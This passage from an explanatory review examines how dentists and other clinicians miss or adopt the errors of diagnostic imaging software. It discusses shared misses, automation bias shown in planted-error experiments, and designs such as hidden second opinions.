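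One study did test software alone on panoramic X-rays and check the results against CBCT. In *Periapical Lesions in Panoramic Radiography and CBCT Imaging*, Kazimierczak, Wajer and colleagues (2024) report that Diagnocat found 33% of the lesions. Human readers found 67%, but fewer than a third of their marks were correct. The study had only 49 patients and about 18 lesions, so these percentages are rough, but they are far below 94%.

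### Misses that the dentist and the software share

Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci (2025) provide the count that is missing from the Munich trial (*The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*). They gave periapical X-rays of 339 teeth to Diagnocat and, separately, to two endodontists, who specialise in root canal treatment. Two other endodontists had read the patients' CBCT scans, which showed lesions at 121 of the teeth. The published totals give this breakdown of the 121:

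| | Endodontists found it | Endodontists missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software found it | 57 | 1 | 58 |
| Software missed it | 22 | 41 | 63 |
| Total | 79 | 42 | 121 |

The endodontists could have reported 22 of the software's 63 misses (35%), because they overlooked the other 41 too. If their misses had been independent, the endodontists and the software would have shared only about 22 rather than 41. Both had trouble with the same X-rays, and Allihaibi and colleagues suggest that the software also inherits human limitations because experts labelled its training images.

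The software's false marks were much easier to catch. It marked 10 healthy teeth, and the endodontists correctly judged all 10 to be healthy. A software maker that relied on their feedback could have learned of every false mark but only about a third of the misses. It would probably learn less in practice, because the endodontists read the X-rays without the software's marks, and seeing the marks might have influenced their judgment. General dentists might also find fewer lesions than these specialists did.

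Some of the missed lesions had left traces on the X-ray. When Allihaibi and colleagues lowered the software's threshold from 50% to 30%, its sensitivity rose from 47.9% to 70.3%, higher than the endodontists' 65.3%. But it also marked 48 healthy teeth, up from 10. The software might learn to separate more of these lesions from healthy bone if it were trained on X-rays that experts had labelled with the help of CBCT. Dentists' corrections could not supply those labels, because the dentists had not seen the lesions.

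### When a missed lesion comes to light

A later CBCT scan can reveal a miss, but few patients have one. In *Use of Cone-Beam Computed Tomography in Endodontics 2025 Update*, the American Association of Endodontists and the American Academy of Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology advise dentists to use CBCT selectively, not routinely, partly because of the radiation. In the Munich trial, the scan's dose-area product (the radiation dose multiplied by the area exposed) was about 13 times that of the panoramic X-ray.

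Dentists also tend to order scans for lesions they already suspect. The patients in Kazimierczak and colleagues' study had CBCT mainly because of a suspicious finding on their panoramic X-ray or an impacted tooth. A lesion that neither the dentist nor the software noticed gives no reason for a scan, so it is usually found by accident. Among Ketabi and colleagues' patients, 69% had a scan at least partly to plan an implant, and only about 7% for a suspected root canal problem.

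This selection can make a clinic's diagnoses look much more accurate than they are. Suppose that a clinic's patients have 1,000 lesions and its dentists find 460 of them. The dentists order scans for half of the lesions they find, while one in twenty of the missed lesions appears on a scan taken for another reason. The clinic then has 230 scans that confirm a finding and 27 that show a missed lesion. Based on these scans, the dentists would appear to have found almost 90% of the lesions, when they found 46%.

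Some patients who never have a scan later develop symptoms. Kazimierczak and colleagues note that most of these lesions cause no symptoms, but Alaqla, Khanagar and colleagues (2025) report in *Application and performance of artificial intelligence-based models in the detection* that some fill with pus and become painful and swollen. This may happen months or years after the X-ray, and the lesion may have developed in the meantime, in which case neither the dentist nor the software made an error. The Munich researchers limited this problem by requiring the two images to be taken no more than seven days apart, but a clinic cannot control when its patients feel pain.

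Treatment can provide further evidence. A dentist who opens a tooth may find that the tissue inside has died, and a laboratory can examine tissue removed during surgery. But dentists open or operate on teeth they already suspect are diseased, so these findings rarely reveal lesions in teeth everyone thought were healthy. Dead tissue inside a tooth also doesn't prove that the bone around the root had a lesion when the dentist took the X-ray.

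Even when a dentist clearly discovers a problem the software missed, the software's maker won't learn about it unless someone goes back to the old X-ray, checks what the software marked and reports the miss. The dentist treating the patient has little reason to do this, and may work at a different clinic from the one that took the X-ray.

Makers could estimate how many lesions their software misses, without relying on dentists to notice them, by running it on X-rays from patients who had a CBCT scan at about the same time for another reason. Patients who need implants are not typical, though, and those in Ketabi and colleagues' study had an average age of 59. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend choosing the patients by a known rule and correcting the results statistically for those left out.

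## Dentists who adopt the software's omissions: the Amsterdam study

If an unmarked tooth reassures dentists, as the Munich results suggested, they may miss disease that they would have found alone. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people at Amsterdam's dental school read the same bitewings twice, first without software and then with it. General dentists and dental radiologists found less of the decay with the software than on their own.

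### How the study worked

Six final-year students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists examined 369 surfaces between teeth on 25 bitewings. The reference standard was the consensus of three other radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, who judged 152 surfaces decayed and 217 sound. The decay was still in the enamel on 96 of the 152 surfaces and had reached the inner dentin on only four, so the test was mainly about early decay.

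For each surface, the readers recorded how deep any decay went, on a four-step scale from sound to inner dentin. They also rated how sure they were, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (definitely). At least four weeks later, they read the X-rays again in a different order, this time with marks from a slightly later version of dentalXrai Pro than the one tested in Munich.

| Readers | Sensitivity without software | Sensitivity with software | Specificity without software | Specificity with software |
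|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 59% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| General dentists | 72% | 64% | 92% | 97% |
| Dental radiologists | 78% | 70% | 91% | 94% |

The software alone had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 99%. It missed about 68 decayed surfaces but marked only about two sound ones as decayed.

### Fewer false alarms, but less decay found

The radiologists' drop from 78% to 70% means that each found about 12 fewer of the 152 decayed surfaces on average, but also raised six or seven fewer false alarms on the 217 sound surfaces. The general dentists also found about 12 fewer decayed surfaces and raised about 11 fewer false alarms. The students found one or two more decayed surfaces and raised about four fewer false alarms.

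The figure of 12 is a net loss. The marks probably also helped the readers notice some decay they had missed the first time, in which case they lost more than 12 of their earlier findings.

The radiologists' results look like a blend of their own judgment and the software's. If a radiologist had adopted the software's answer on a random 35% of the surfaces and kept their own on the rest, their expected sensitivity would be 70% and their specificity 94%, which is what the group scored. But a radiologist who began to require stronger evidence before reporting decay would also find less of it and raise fewer false alarms, and we can't tell from the group averages which explanation is right.

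The confidence intervals give a further hint that students and general dentists were following the marks. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues measured agreement with the reference standard using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The confidence interval for kappa narrowed from 0.49–0.70 to 0.62–0.71 among students and from 0.63–0.78 to 0.67–0.76 among general dentists, but it did not narrow among radiologists. The team calculated these intervals by resampling the readers, so a narrower interval means that the readers differed less, as they would if they all relied on the same marks.

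If dentists adopted the software's omissions, its maker could learn less from them. Without the software, the average radiologist found 35 more decayed surfaces than the software did, and so found at least 35 of the 68 that it missed. With the software, that minimum fell to 23. If the maker judged its product by how often dentists agreed with it, the software would appear to have improved.

### Why only the students' improvement was significant

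The study's main statistical result seems more favourable to the software. The team scored each reading by how many steps it was from the reference standard on the four-step scale, then compared the two sessions with a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and between surfaces. An odds ratio above 1 in this model means that readings tended to be closer to the reference standard with the software.

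The odds ratio for students was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.45), a small but statistically significant improvement. It was 1.10 for general dentists (0.92 to 1.36) and 0.87 for radiologists (0.73 to 1.05), neither of which was statistically significant.

General dentists could have a ratio above 1 while finding less decay because the model counts every surface, and most surfaces were sound. Avoiding a false alarm can therefore make up for missing a lesion. Missing enamel decay also puts a reader only one step from the reference standard, the same distance as finding the decay but thinking it has reached the dentin. These errors are different for the patient, because the expert panel recommended monitoring 87 of the 96 surfaces with enamel decay, and a dentist can't monitor decay they haven't found.

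The lack of a significant change among the experts is weak evidence that the software didn't affect them. In the team's simulations, the chance of detecting an effect was 94% for students, but only 70% for radiologists and 40% for general dentists. The radiologists' interval is compatible with both a considerable loss of accuracy and a slight gain. The model also did not include a separate test of the drop in sensitivity.

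The students may need the marks on the screen to keep their improvement. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026), 79 students in Saudi Arabia had an hour's training, either with Pearl's software or without it. In a test without software the next day, the two groups scored almost the same (27.7 and 27.4 out of 60), and neither had improved since before the training.

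### Confidence in wrong answers

A clinic can't double-check every reading, but it could ask a second dentist to look at the ones the first was unsure about. This works only if dentists tend to be less sure when they are wrong. In the Amsterdam study, all three groups gave higher average confidence ratings to correct readings than to incorrect ones, as long as they worked without the software.

With the software, participants were more confident in their wrong answers as well as their right ones. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also shrank among students and general dentists, but remained clearer among radiologists.

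As an invented example, suppose a dentist misreads 50 surfaces, and a second dentist rechecks every reading that the first rated below "quite sure". If the first dentist rated 30 of the 50 errors that low, the second has a chance to correct those 30, and 20 escape the recheck. If the software makes the first dentist more confident, so that only 15 of the 50 errors are rated that low, 35 escape.

Higher confidence could also reduce feedback, because a dentist who feels sure has little reason to send a comment or ask for another scan. A dentist who sees that the software also left a surface unmarked may treat this as an independent second opinion, even if the missing mark influenced their own judgment.

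The software may not have caused the rise in confidence, because readers may feel surer the second time they see an X-ray even without it. In the Munich trial, which had no second reading, Pul and colleagues found that average confidence was only slightly higher with the software (3.59 against 3.53 on a five-point scale), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues recommend that software display its level of certainty for each part of the image. This could be particularly useful on unmarked surfaces, because a surface that scored just below the software's threshold currently looks the same to the dentist as one that scored close to zero.

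### Where dentists look when the marks are on

Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues attribute their results to anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggestion and adjust too little from it. They think the readers trusted the surfaces the software left unmarked and examined them less closely. They did not record where the readers looked, but an earlier trial in Berlin did.

In *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection*, Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues (2023) tracked the eye movements of 22 dentists with a camera below the screen. Each dentist read 20 bitewings and drew slips of paper to decide which ten to read with an early version of dentalXrai Pro. The researchers counted fixations, the brief pauses when the eye rests on one spot.

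| Teeth | Median fixations per X-ray without software | Median fixations per X-ray with software |
|---|---|---|
| No decay or restoration | 32 | 25 |
| Decay | 17 | 17 |
| Restoration, such as a filling or crown | 47 | 68 |

Dentists using the software looked less often at healthy teeth and more often at teeth with restorations, but they didn't look more often at decayed teeth. The software coloured restorations blue and decay red, and Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues suggest that the large blue areas attracted more attention than the small red ones. The dentists also searched slightly less systematically, moving less often from one tooth to its neighbour and more often to the opposite jaw.

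Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues call this viewing behaviour more efficient. It is efficient if the unmarked teeth are healthy, but a dentist can't know that without looking. The researchers grouped the teeth by whether they were decayed, not by whether the software had marked them. Their results therefore don't show whether dentists neglected the decayed teeth that the software missed, as the anchoring explanation predicts.

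The differences in the table are also fairly weak evidence. Four of the paper's 27 measurements of gaze differed significantly, and chance alone would produce one or two. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the software.

Most dentists in Berlin began reading without the marks. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, analysed the same trial and found that dentists switched the marks on after an average of 44% of their reading time. They kept them on for about a quarter of the time, apparently to check conclusions they had already reached. This habit may protect a dentist's own findings if the dentist doesn't withdraw them once the marks appear. The trial did not record the dentists' conclusions before they switched the marks on, so nobody can tell how often they withdrew a finding.

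### Whether the software caused the change

All 18 readers in Amsterdam worked without the software first, so anything else that changed between the sessions could also have affected the results. The readers may have been stricter the second time, or less patient with images they had already examined. The four-week gap and the new order of the X-rays made it harder for readers to remember individual answers, but didn't remove these effects.

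The same problem affects the time saved. The readers finished the second session 12 minutes faster on average, but this may partly reflect practice. In Berlin, where the dentists hadn't read the X-rays before, they took a median of 109 seconds per image with the software and 87 seconds without it, although the difference was not significant.

Researchers could solve the problem by having half of the readers start with the software. Chaple Gil, Suazo Galdames and colleagues (2026) recommend varying the order this way in their review of 28 studies, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*. In a Dutch trial, according to MedPath's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, one group of dentists starts with the software and the other without it, and they swap after a month. Until such a trial repeats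 the Amsterdam result, the best support for that result is a similar fall in sensitivity among senior dentists in Munich, where a random draw decided which X-rays they read with the software.

The reference standard is another weakness, because the expert panel had only the same bitewings to go by. Members of the Amsterdam team had already shown how much early decay such readings can miss. For *Enhancement of early proximal caries annotations in radiographs* (Gonzalez Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues, 2024), they took X-rays of 179 extracted teeth and scanned the teeth with micro-CT, a high-resolution method unsuitable for patients. Three dentists reading the X-rays found an average of 42% of the early decay visible on the scans. For a later study, *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues, 2025), they trained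 software on labels that dentists had agreed on. The software's sensitivity was 44% against dentists' consensus labels and 33% against micro-CT.

If the expert panel also missed some decay, some of the "false alarms" that readers stopped marking when they used the software were correct findings. The fall in the number of marks doesn't depend on the panel's judgment. The average radiologist marked about 138 surfaces without the software and 119 with it, and the average general dentist went from 127 to 104. Both groups moved closer to the software's total of about 86.

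The study also tested only one product, and all its readers came from one institution. To show that a particular missing mark changed a particular reading, researchers would need to control the marks, as they do in experiments with planted errors.

### Software that finds more than the dentist

A study led from Peking University had a much better result. In *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists*, Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 12 dentists with at most three years' experience read 402 panoramic X-rays with and without software, in random order and four weeks apart. Sensitivity rose from 67.4% to 82.4%, which means each dentist found on average about 67 more of the 447 decayed teeth. Specificity hardly changed (97.2% and 97.4%). All 12 dentists found more decay with the software.

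The main difference from the Amsterdam study is that this software was better than its users at finding decay. On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 79.2%, against 67.4% for the unaided dentists, and its specificity was also slightly higher. A dentist who moved towards its judgment would therefore usually improve, whereas an Amsterdam radiologist who moved towards dentalXrai Pro's would lose correct findings. The two results are compatible if dentists tend to follow the software in both cases.

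In the Peking study, the dentists can't have only followed the software, because their sensitivity when using it was higher than the software's own. The software missed about 93 decayed teeth, and the average dentist must have found at least 14 of them. The dentists could examine each X-ray before switching on the software's marks, which may have helped them keep their own findings. It isn't clear how many of the 93 they would have found without the software.

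The Peking result may not apply to early decay, because Wu and colleagues counted only decay that extended beyond the enamel, while most of the decayed surfaces in Amsterdam had decay in the enamel alone. The Peking study also included few experienced dentists, the group in which the Amsterdam and Munich studies suggest a loss. Its reference standard was expert opinion on the same panoramic images. The team developed the software it tested, and three of its members are affiliated with the company DeepCare.

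Results from the Berlin trial also suggest that dentists adopt the software's strengths and weaknesses. The trial used an early version of dentalXrai Pro, which had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 75%, according to Castner and colleagues. These figures are almost the reverse of the later version's in Amsterdam, although the two tests used different images. Chaple Gil and colleagues report that the Berlin dentists' sensitivity rose from 72% to 81% with the software. Dentists who use the same brand may therefore find more decay with one version and less with another.

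In an older study, dentists adopted the software's false marks rather than its omissions. *The ADEPT study* (Devlin, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested AssistDent, a British program that points an arrow at suspected enamel decay. It randomly assigned 12 dentists to read 24 bitewings with the arrows and 11 to read them without. Three of its four authors were directors or staff of the company that makes AssistDent.

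The dentists with the software found 75.8% of the enamel decay, compared with 44.3% for the others, but their specificity was lower, at 85.4% compared with 96.3%. On average, a dentist with the software found about 20 more of the 65 decayed surfaces but wrongly marked about 35 of the 241 healthy ones, compared with nine for a dentist without it. Devlin and colleagues consider the extra false alarms a reasonable trade-off because dentists should treat enamel decay with preventive care rather than a filling.

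These false alarms are unlikely to be real decay missing from the reference standard, because the researchers counted enamel decay as present if even one of their experts had marked it. The dentists could see every arrow and had a button for deleting the wrong ones, but they still ended up with about four times as many false marks as the dentists who had started with an unmarked image.

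## What clinicians do when the software is deliberately wrong: the mammography experiment

Researchers can plant errors to test whether a wrong mark changes a clinician's answer, which the average scores from Munich and Amsterdam could not show. They collect images whose correct answers they know, attach a wrong output to some of them, and don't tell the clinicians which ones. If clinician review works, clinicians should do about as well on those images as they would have without the software.

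Planting errors in the software's output is the most direct test of clinician review because the researchers know every error in advance. In a clinic, errors that go unnoticed can't be counted. An ordinary reader study solves that problem, but it contains few errors if the software is good. A product that is wrong on 5% of images makes only two errors in a set of 40, while a researcher can plant a dozen.

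Most of these experiments test for automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. A clinician with this bias may treat a false mark as disease or stop searching an area because the software left it unmarked.

### The nearest dental experiment

No experiment seems to have tested practising dentists with a set of planted errors. The closest, *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making* (Glick, Clayton and colleagues, 2022), used a real error made by the researchers' own software. Forty-one dental students in Houston checked five teeth for furcation involvement, a loss of bone between the roots of a molar. Randomly chosen students saw the software's marks next to the plain X-rays. The software agreed with three experienced gum specialists on four teeth, but on the fifth it marked bone loss where they had found none.

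Students who saw the false mark were more likely to report bone loss at that tooth than students who saw only the X-ray. The two groups did not differ significantly at the other four teeth, so the software had no clear benefit where it was right.

The evidence from dental imaging is thin. With five comparisons, chance would produce at least one significant difference about 23% of the time, although the difference here appeared at the one tooth where automation bias predicts it. The specialists also judged the same X-rays as the students, and often disagreed before settling on an answer. Larger experiments come from other branches of medicine, mainly breast screening.

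### Wrong suggestions on twelve mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image is, which guides whether the patient needs a biopsy. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each mammogram and made it appear to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

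| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the average inexperienced radiologist gave two or three correct ratings and the average very experienced one gave five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also more easily led into choosing a category that was too high, an error that can send a healthy patient for a biopsy.

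The three groups scored almost the same when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on those cases could not tell which of them would catch the software's errors.

These percentages don't transfer directly to a clinic. The product was simulated, and it made ten correct suggestions before the main set, where it was wrong on 30% of the mammograms. Radiologists who use a real product for months may learn where it tends to fail. They may also grow less watchful, because a product that is nearly always right gives them little practice at spotting its errors. It is therefore unclear whether the problem would be larger or smaller in a clinic than in the experiment.

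The table also compares results for different mammograms. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly alone. Harder images are unlikely to explain all of the fall from 80% to 20%, but they could explain part of it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of AI-assisted diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing, not as a demonstrated effect.

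### Errors the clinician would have made anyway

When a clinician and the software give the same wrong answer, the clinician may have adopted the software's answer or made the same mistake independently. Researchers need a control arm to distinguish the two, meaning a comparison group that works on similar cases without seeing the software's output.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while a diagnostic assistant analysed the conversation. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, the doctor saw the assistant's suggestions. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor did not see them.

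The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where the doctor could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (56.9%). In the control arm, where the suggestions were hidden, the first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40.4%), so a match doesn't by itself show that the assistant misled the doctor.

The visible suggestion can therefore account for a difference of only about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). After adjustment for doctors and cases, the confidence interval ran from about 3 points in the opposite direction to 37 points. There were too few wrong suggestions to distinguish a large effect from none.

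The 40% shows that doctors and software often make the same mistakes without influencing each other, just as the endodontists and Diagnocat missed many of the same lesions. Making doctors more sceptical of the software would not correct these errors, because the doctors believe the wrong answer too.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) provides the counts needed to separate the two kinds of error. In the study, 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, watched 96 videos and judged whether each showed cancer or its early stages. The videos were of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Pathologists had examined tissue from every case, so the reference standard was strong. The software's errors were real, not planted. The table covers 1,034 pairs of decisions,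 one without the software and one with it.

| Endoscopist's decision | Software correct | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong without software, right with it | 86 | 5 |
| Right without software, wrong with it | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong both times | 154 | 79 |
| Total | 880 | 154 |

When the software was wrong, the endoscopists' share of correct decisions fell from 45% without it to 36% with it. Their decisions with it were wrong in 99 of 154 cases (64%), which is almost as bad as the mammography result, but this overstates the software's effect because they had been wrong in 79 of those 99 cases without it. When the software was correct, their share of correct decisions rose from 73% to 81%.

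Software can therefore improve the average result even though clinicians catch few of its errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, reports that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback from the software and fell by 4.8 points after wrong feedback. With those figures, the feedback would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points after correct feedback and lost 9.6 after wrong feedback, so the threshold for them would be about 42%.

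Such gains have occurred in real screening programmes. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Planted-error experiments test only whether a clinician's check removes the software's errors. They don't show that clinicians would be better off without software, and a rise in average accuracy doesn't show that the check works.

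### False marks and misses in later tests

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a Munich experiment on whether radiologists can resist a program's false marks. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial program called mdbrain, with at least four weeks between the two readings. The researchers had picked ten of the scans because mdbrain had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm, usually where the vessel looped or branched.

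Each group of three radiologists gave 30 ratings of these false marks. The least experienced group rated the spots as certainly normal 19 times without the program but only 7 times with it, and their recommendations for follow-up MRI scans rose from 9 to 21. Among moderately experienced radiologists, "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, a difference that was not statistically significant. The very experienced group gave 19 such ratings both with and without the program.

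The program misled the novices but also helped them, as they found every aneurysm with it and only 69% without it. The very experienced group, which did not appear to be misled, had only three people. All nine participants were told to look at the program's marks before the scan itself, which not every clinician does.

Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. The hospital's records would then count the mark as accepted despite the radiologist's doubt. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar gap between opinion and action among trainees in a breast-imaging simulation with planted errors. When trainees rated an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still chose the management that fitted the estimate in 19.4%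 of cases. Counting overrides from the diagnoses would therefore give a different number than counting them from the management choices.

The aneurysm study did not test misses by the program, and many of its readers said they weren't worried about them because they assumed the makers had tuned it to find everything. *Automation bias in action*, a Nottingham study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, gives reason to worry. Its ten readers came from the National Health Service's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), they read 60 cases first without software and then, six weeks later, with a commercial product. The product's errors included 14 missed cancers and 14 cases with false marks.

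On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. On the cases with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39% with the software. This may be because the software displayed a score beside each mark, and a low score reassured readers about something they would otherwise have reported. On one normal mammogram, the scores were between 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who reported a false finding dropped from six to two.

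As in Amsterdam, everyone read without the software first, so they may simply have become stricter by the second session. Eye tracking provides a little evidence of reduced attention. On the cancers the software had missed, the readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often (0.44 times per second instead of 0.47).

Experience thus seems to protect clinicians better against the software's false marks than against its misses, although the two studies involved different products and diseases. The dental results are consistent with this, since the radiologists whom Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues tested also reported less disease when the software left it unmarked.

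### When the clinician wrongly rejects correct advice

It is tempting to treat each override as a report of a software error. The Barrett's oesophagus counts show how misleading that could be. In 165 of the 1,034 decisions (16%), the endoscopist using the software was wrong although its advice was correct. Most of these were cases in which they had been wrong without it and stayed wrong. In 11, they had the right answer without the software and the wrong one with it, despite correct advice. (The abstract describes these as 9% of initially correct diagnoses, but they are 9% of the 122 decisions that changed.)

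If we treat the task as a yes-or-no question, the endoscopists overrode the software 220 times. The software was right in 165 of those cases and wrong in 55, so only a quarter of the overrides were correct. Retraining the software on all 220 as corrections would give it three wrong labels for every right one.

If the software were more accurate, a smaller share of overrides would reveal its errors. If its accuracy rose from 85% to 95% and endoscopists rejected correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before, then out of 1,000 decisions they would reject about 178 correct outputs and about 18 wrong ones. Only about one override in eleven would reveal a software error. Clinicians might come to trust a better product more and reject fewer of its correct outputs, but they would probably reject fewer of its errors too.

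The mammography experiment shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating to 17.7% of the mammograms with correct suggestions. If that percentage applies to the 28 correct suggestions in the main set, each of these radiologists rejected about five correct suggestions and corrected five or six wrong ones. An inexperienced radiologist rejected about six correct suggestions and corrected two or three wrong ones.

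Roser and colleagues attribute much of the mistaken rejection to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a program's judgment. That explanation may be too strong for endoscopists who looked at the same video and remained unconvinced. When interviewed, they often couldn't give a reason for ignoring the advice except that it "did not feel right". The maker would have learned little from a comment box, and someone would have had to check the tissue to find out who was right.

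### Changing what appears on the screen

Several proposed remedies change how the software presents its output but not the clinician's role. Researchers in Rhode Island tested two of them on chest X-rays. Radiologists decided whether each of 90 patients needed a follow-up scan for possible lung cancer. They read the images four times, at least a month apart. They did one reading without AI and the other three with AI results that the researchers had invented. Twelve of the results were wrong in the same way each time.

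| Condition | Cancers missed when AI wrongly reported "normal" | False alarms when AI wrongly reported "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file, no outline | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no outline | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

In this study, the same radiologists had also read the same images without AI, so the comparison doesn't have the main weakness of the mammography experiment. Wrong AI results clearly made them miss cancers that they had almost always caught alone.

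The evidence for the remedies is weaker. The analysis included five radiologists and four planted misses, giving 20 readings per condition. The drop from 33.0% to 20.7% with an outline is a difference of two or three readings. The drop in false alarms when radiologists believed the result would be deleted, from 86.0% to 80.5%, is a difference of about two readings out of 40. Both drops were statistically significant, but the outlined version always came last, so practice may have contributed.

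An outline can't mark a cancer that the software missed. The researchers suggest that outlines on the other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for images without one. Dental products already outline their findings, but this did not prevent the losses in Amsterdam.

The radiologists in the aneurysm study described feeling pressure because a lawyer might later use a recorded disagreement with the software. Deleting the software's result is meant to relieve that pressure, but it also means nobody can later establish that the software was wrong. A clinic could try storing the result outside the patient's file for quality checks, though a court might still be able to obtain it.

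Heat maps, a more elaborate kind of outline, colour the parts of the image that most influenced the software. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested them with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the software's ratings by one category. When the software's rating appeared first, the radiologists followed the altered rating in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

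That is the largest improvement from any of these interface changes, but every radiologist saw the heat maps in the final round, after already reading the same mammograms twice.

Another idea is to display the software's confidence. Dratsch recommended this to the Radiological Society of North America, along with teaching users how the system reaches its answers and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, studied 11 clinicians who used software to read ultrasound images of the bile ducts. The odds that a clinician's answer matched the software's were more than twice as high when the displayed confidence was high. Part of this may be because confidence was high on easy images, where the clinician would have agreed anyway. If users do respond to the score itself, displaying it will help only when higher confidence means fewer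 errors. Displaying uncalibrated scores, such as those of the dental program ClinicalAID, could make the software's mistakes more convincing.

### Training clinicians and asking for their answer first

In *Automation bias*, a letter to the *British Dental Journal*, Mehrabanian (2026) proposes showing trainee dentists incorrect AI outputs so that they learn to look for them. This is a sensible use of planted errors, but the letter reports no test of it. General training in how AI works may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors who had received such training.

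Clinicians could also commit to an answer before they see the software's. In the Milan experiment, radiologists did this for half of the altered ratings. They changed a correct rating to match the software's wrong one in 33.9% of these cases, hardly better than the 36.1% in which they followed the wrong rating when they saw it first.

If the clinic stores the radiologist's first answer, a reviewer can see that the radiologist disagreed with the software before changing their mind. Without that record, the case looks like ordinary agreement.

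### Hiding the software's answer

A dental team in Copenhagen avoided the problem by never showing the clinician the software's answer. *AI-initiated second opinions* (Dascalu, Ramezanzade and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. A dentist makes a decision while the software makes its own in the background. If they agree, the dentist's decision stands. If they disagree, a second dentist examines the case, also without seeing the software's answer, and makes the final decision.

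The researchers tested the design on 290 patients with deep decay. The task was to predict whether removing the decay would expose the pulp. All the patients had already been treated, so the reference standard was the actual outcome, not another dentist's opinion. Twenty-five dental students made predictions from the X-rays. Whenever a student and the software disagreed, a computer simulated a second opinion by picking another student's existing answer at random. The simulation was run 1,000 times.

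The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines positive predictive value (also called precision) and sensitivity (also called recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the Cyprus test of Diagnocat, precision was 0.647 and recall was 0.731, which gives an F1 of 0.69. A program that marked every surface would have perfect recall, but a precision of only 0.125 and an F1 of 0.22. The Copenhagen team calculated one F1 for predicting exposure and another for predicting no exposure, and averaged the two. A student who always predicted "no exposure" would average about 0.43.

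| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| One student | 0.586 |
| Majority vote of three students | 0.608 |
| One student, with a second when the software disagreed | 0.645 |
| Software alone | 0.71 |

The triggered second opinion scored higher than the majority vote and took much less work. Students and software disagreed on 1,085 of 3,624 readings, so only about 30% of readings needed a second student, whereas a majority vote always needs three people. The triggered second opinion also scored higher than two experienced dentists working alone, who reached 0.595 and 0.598.

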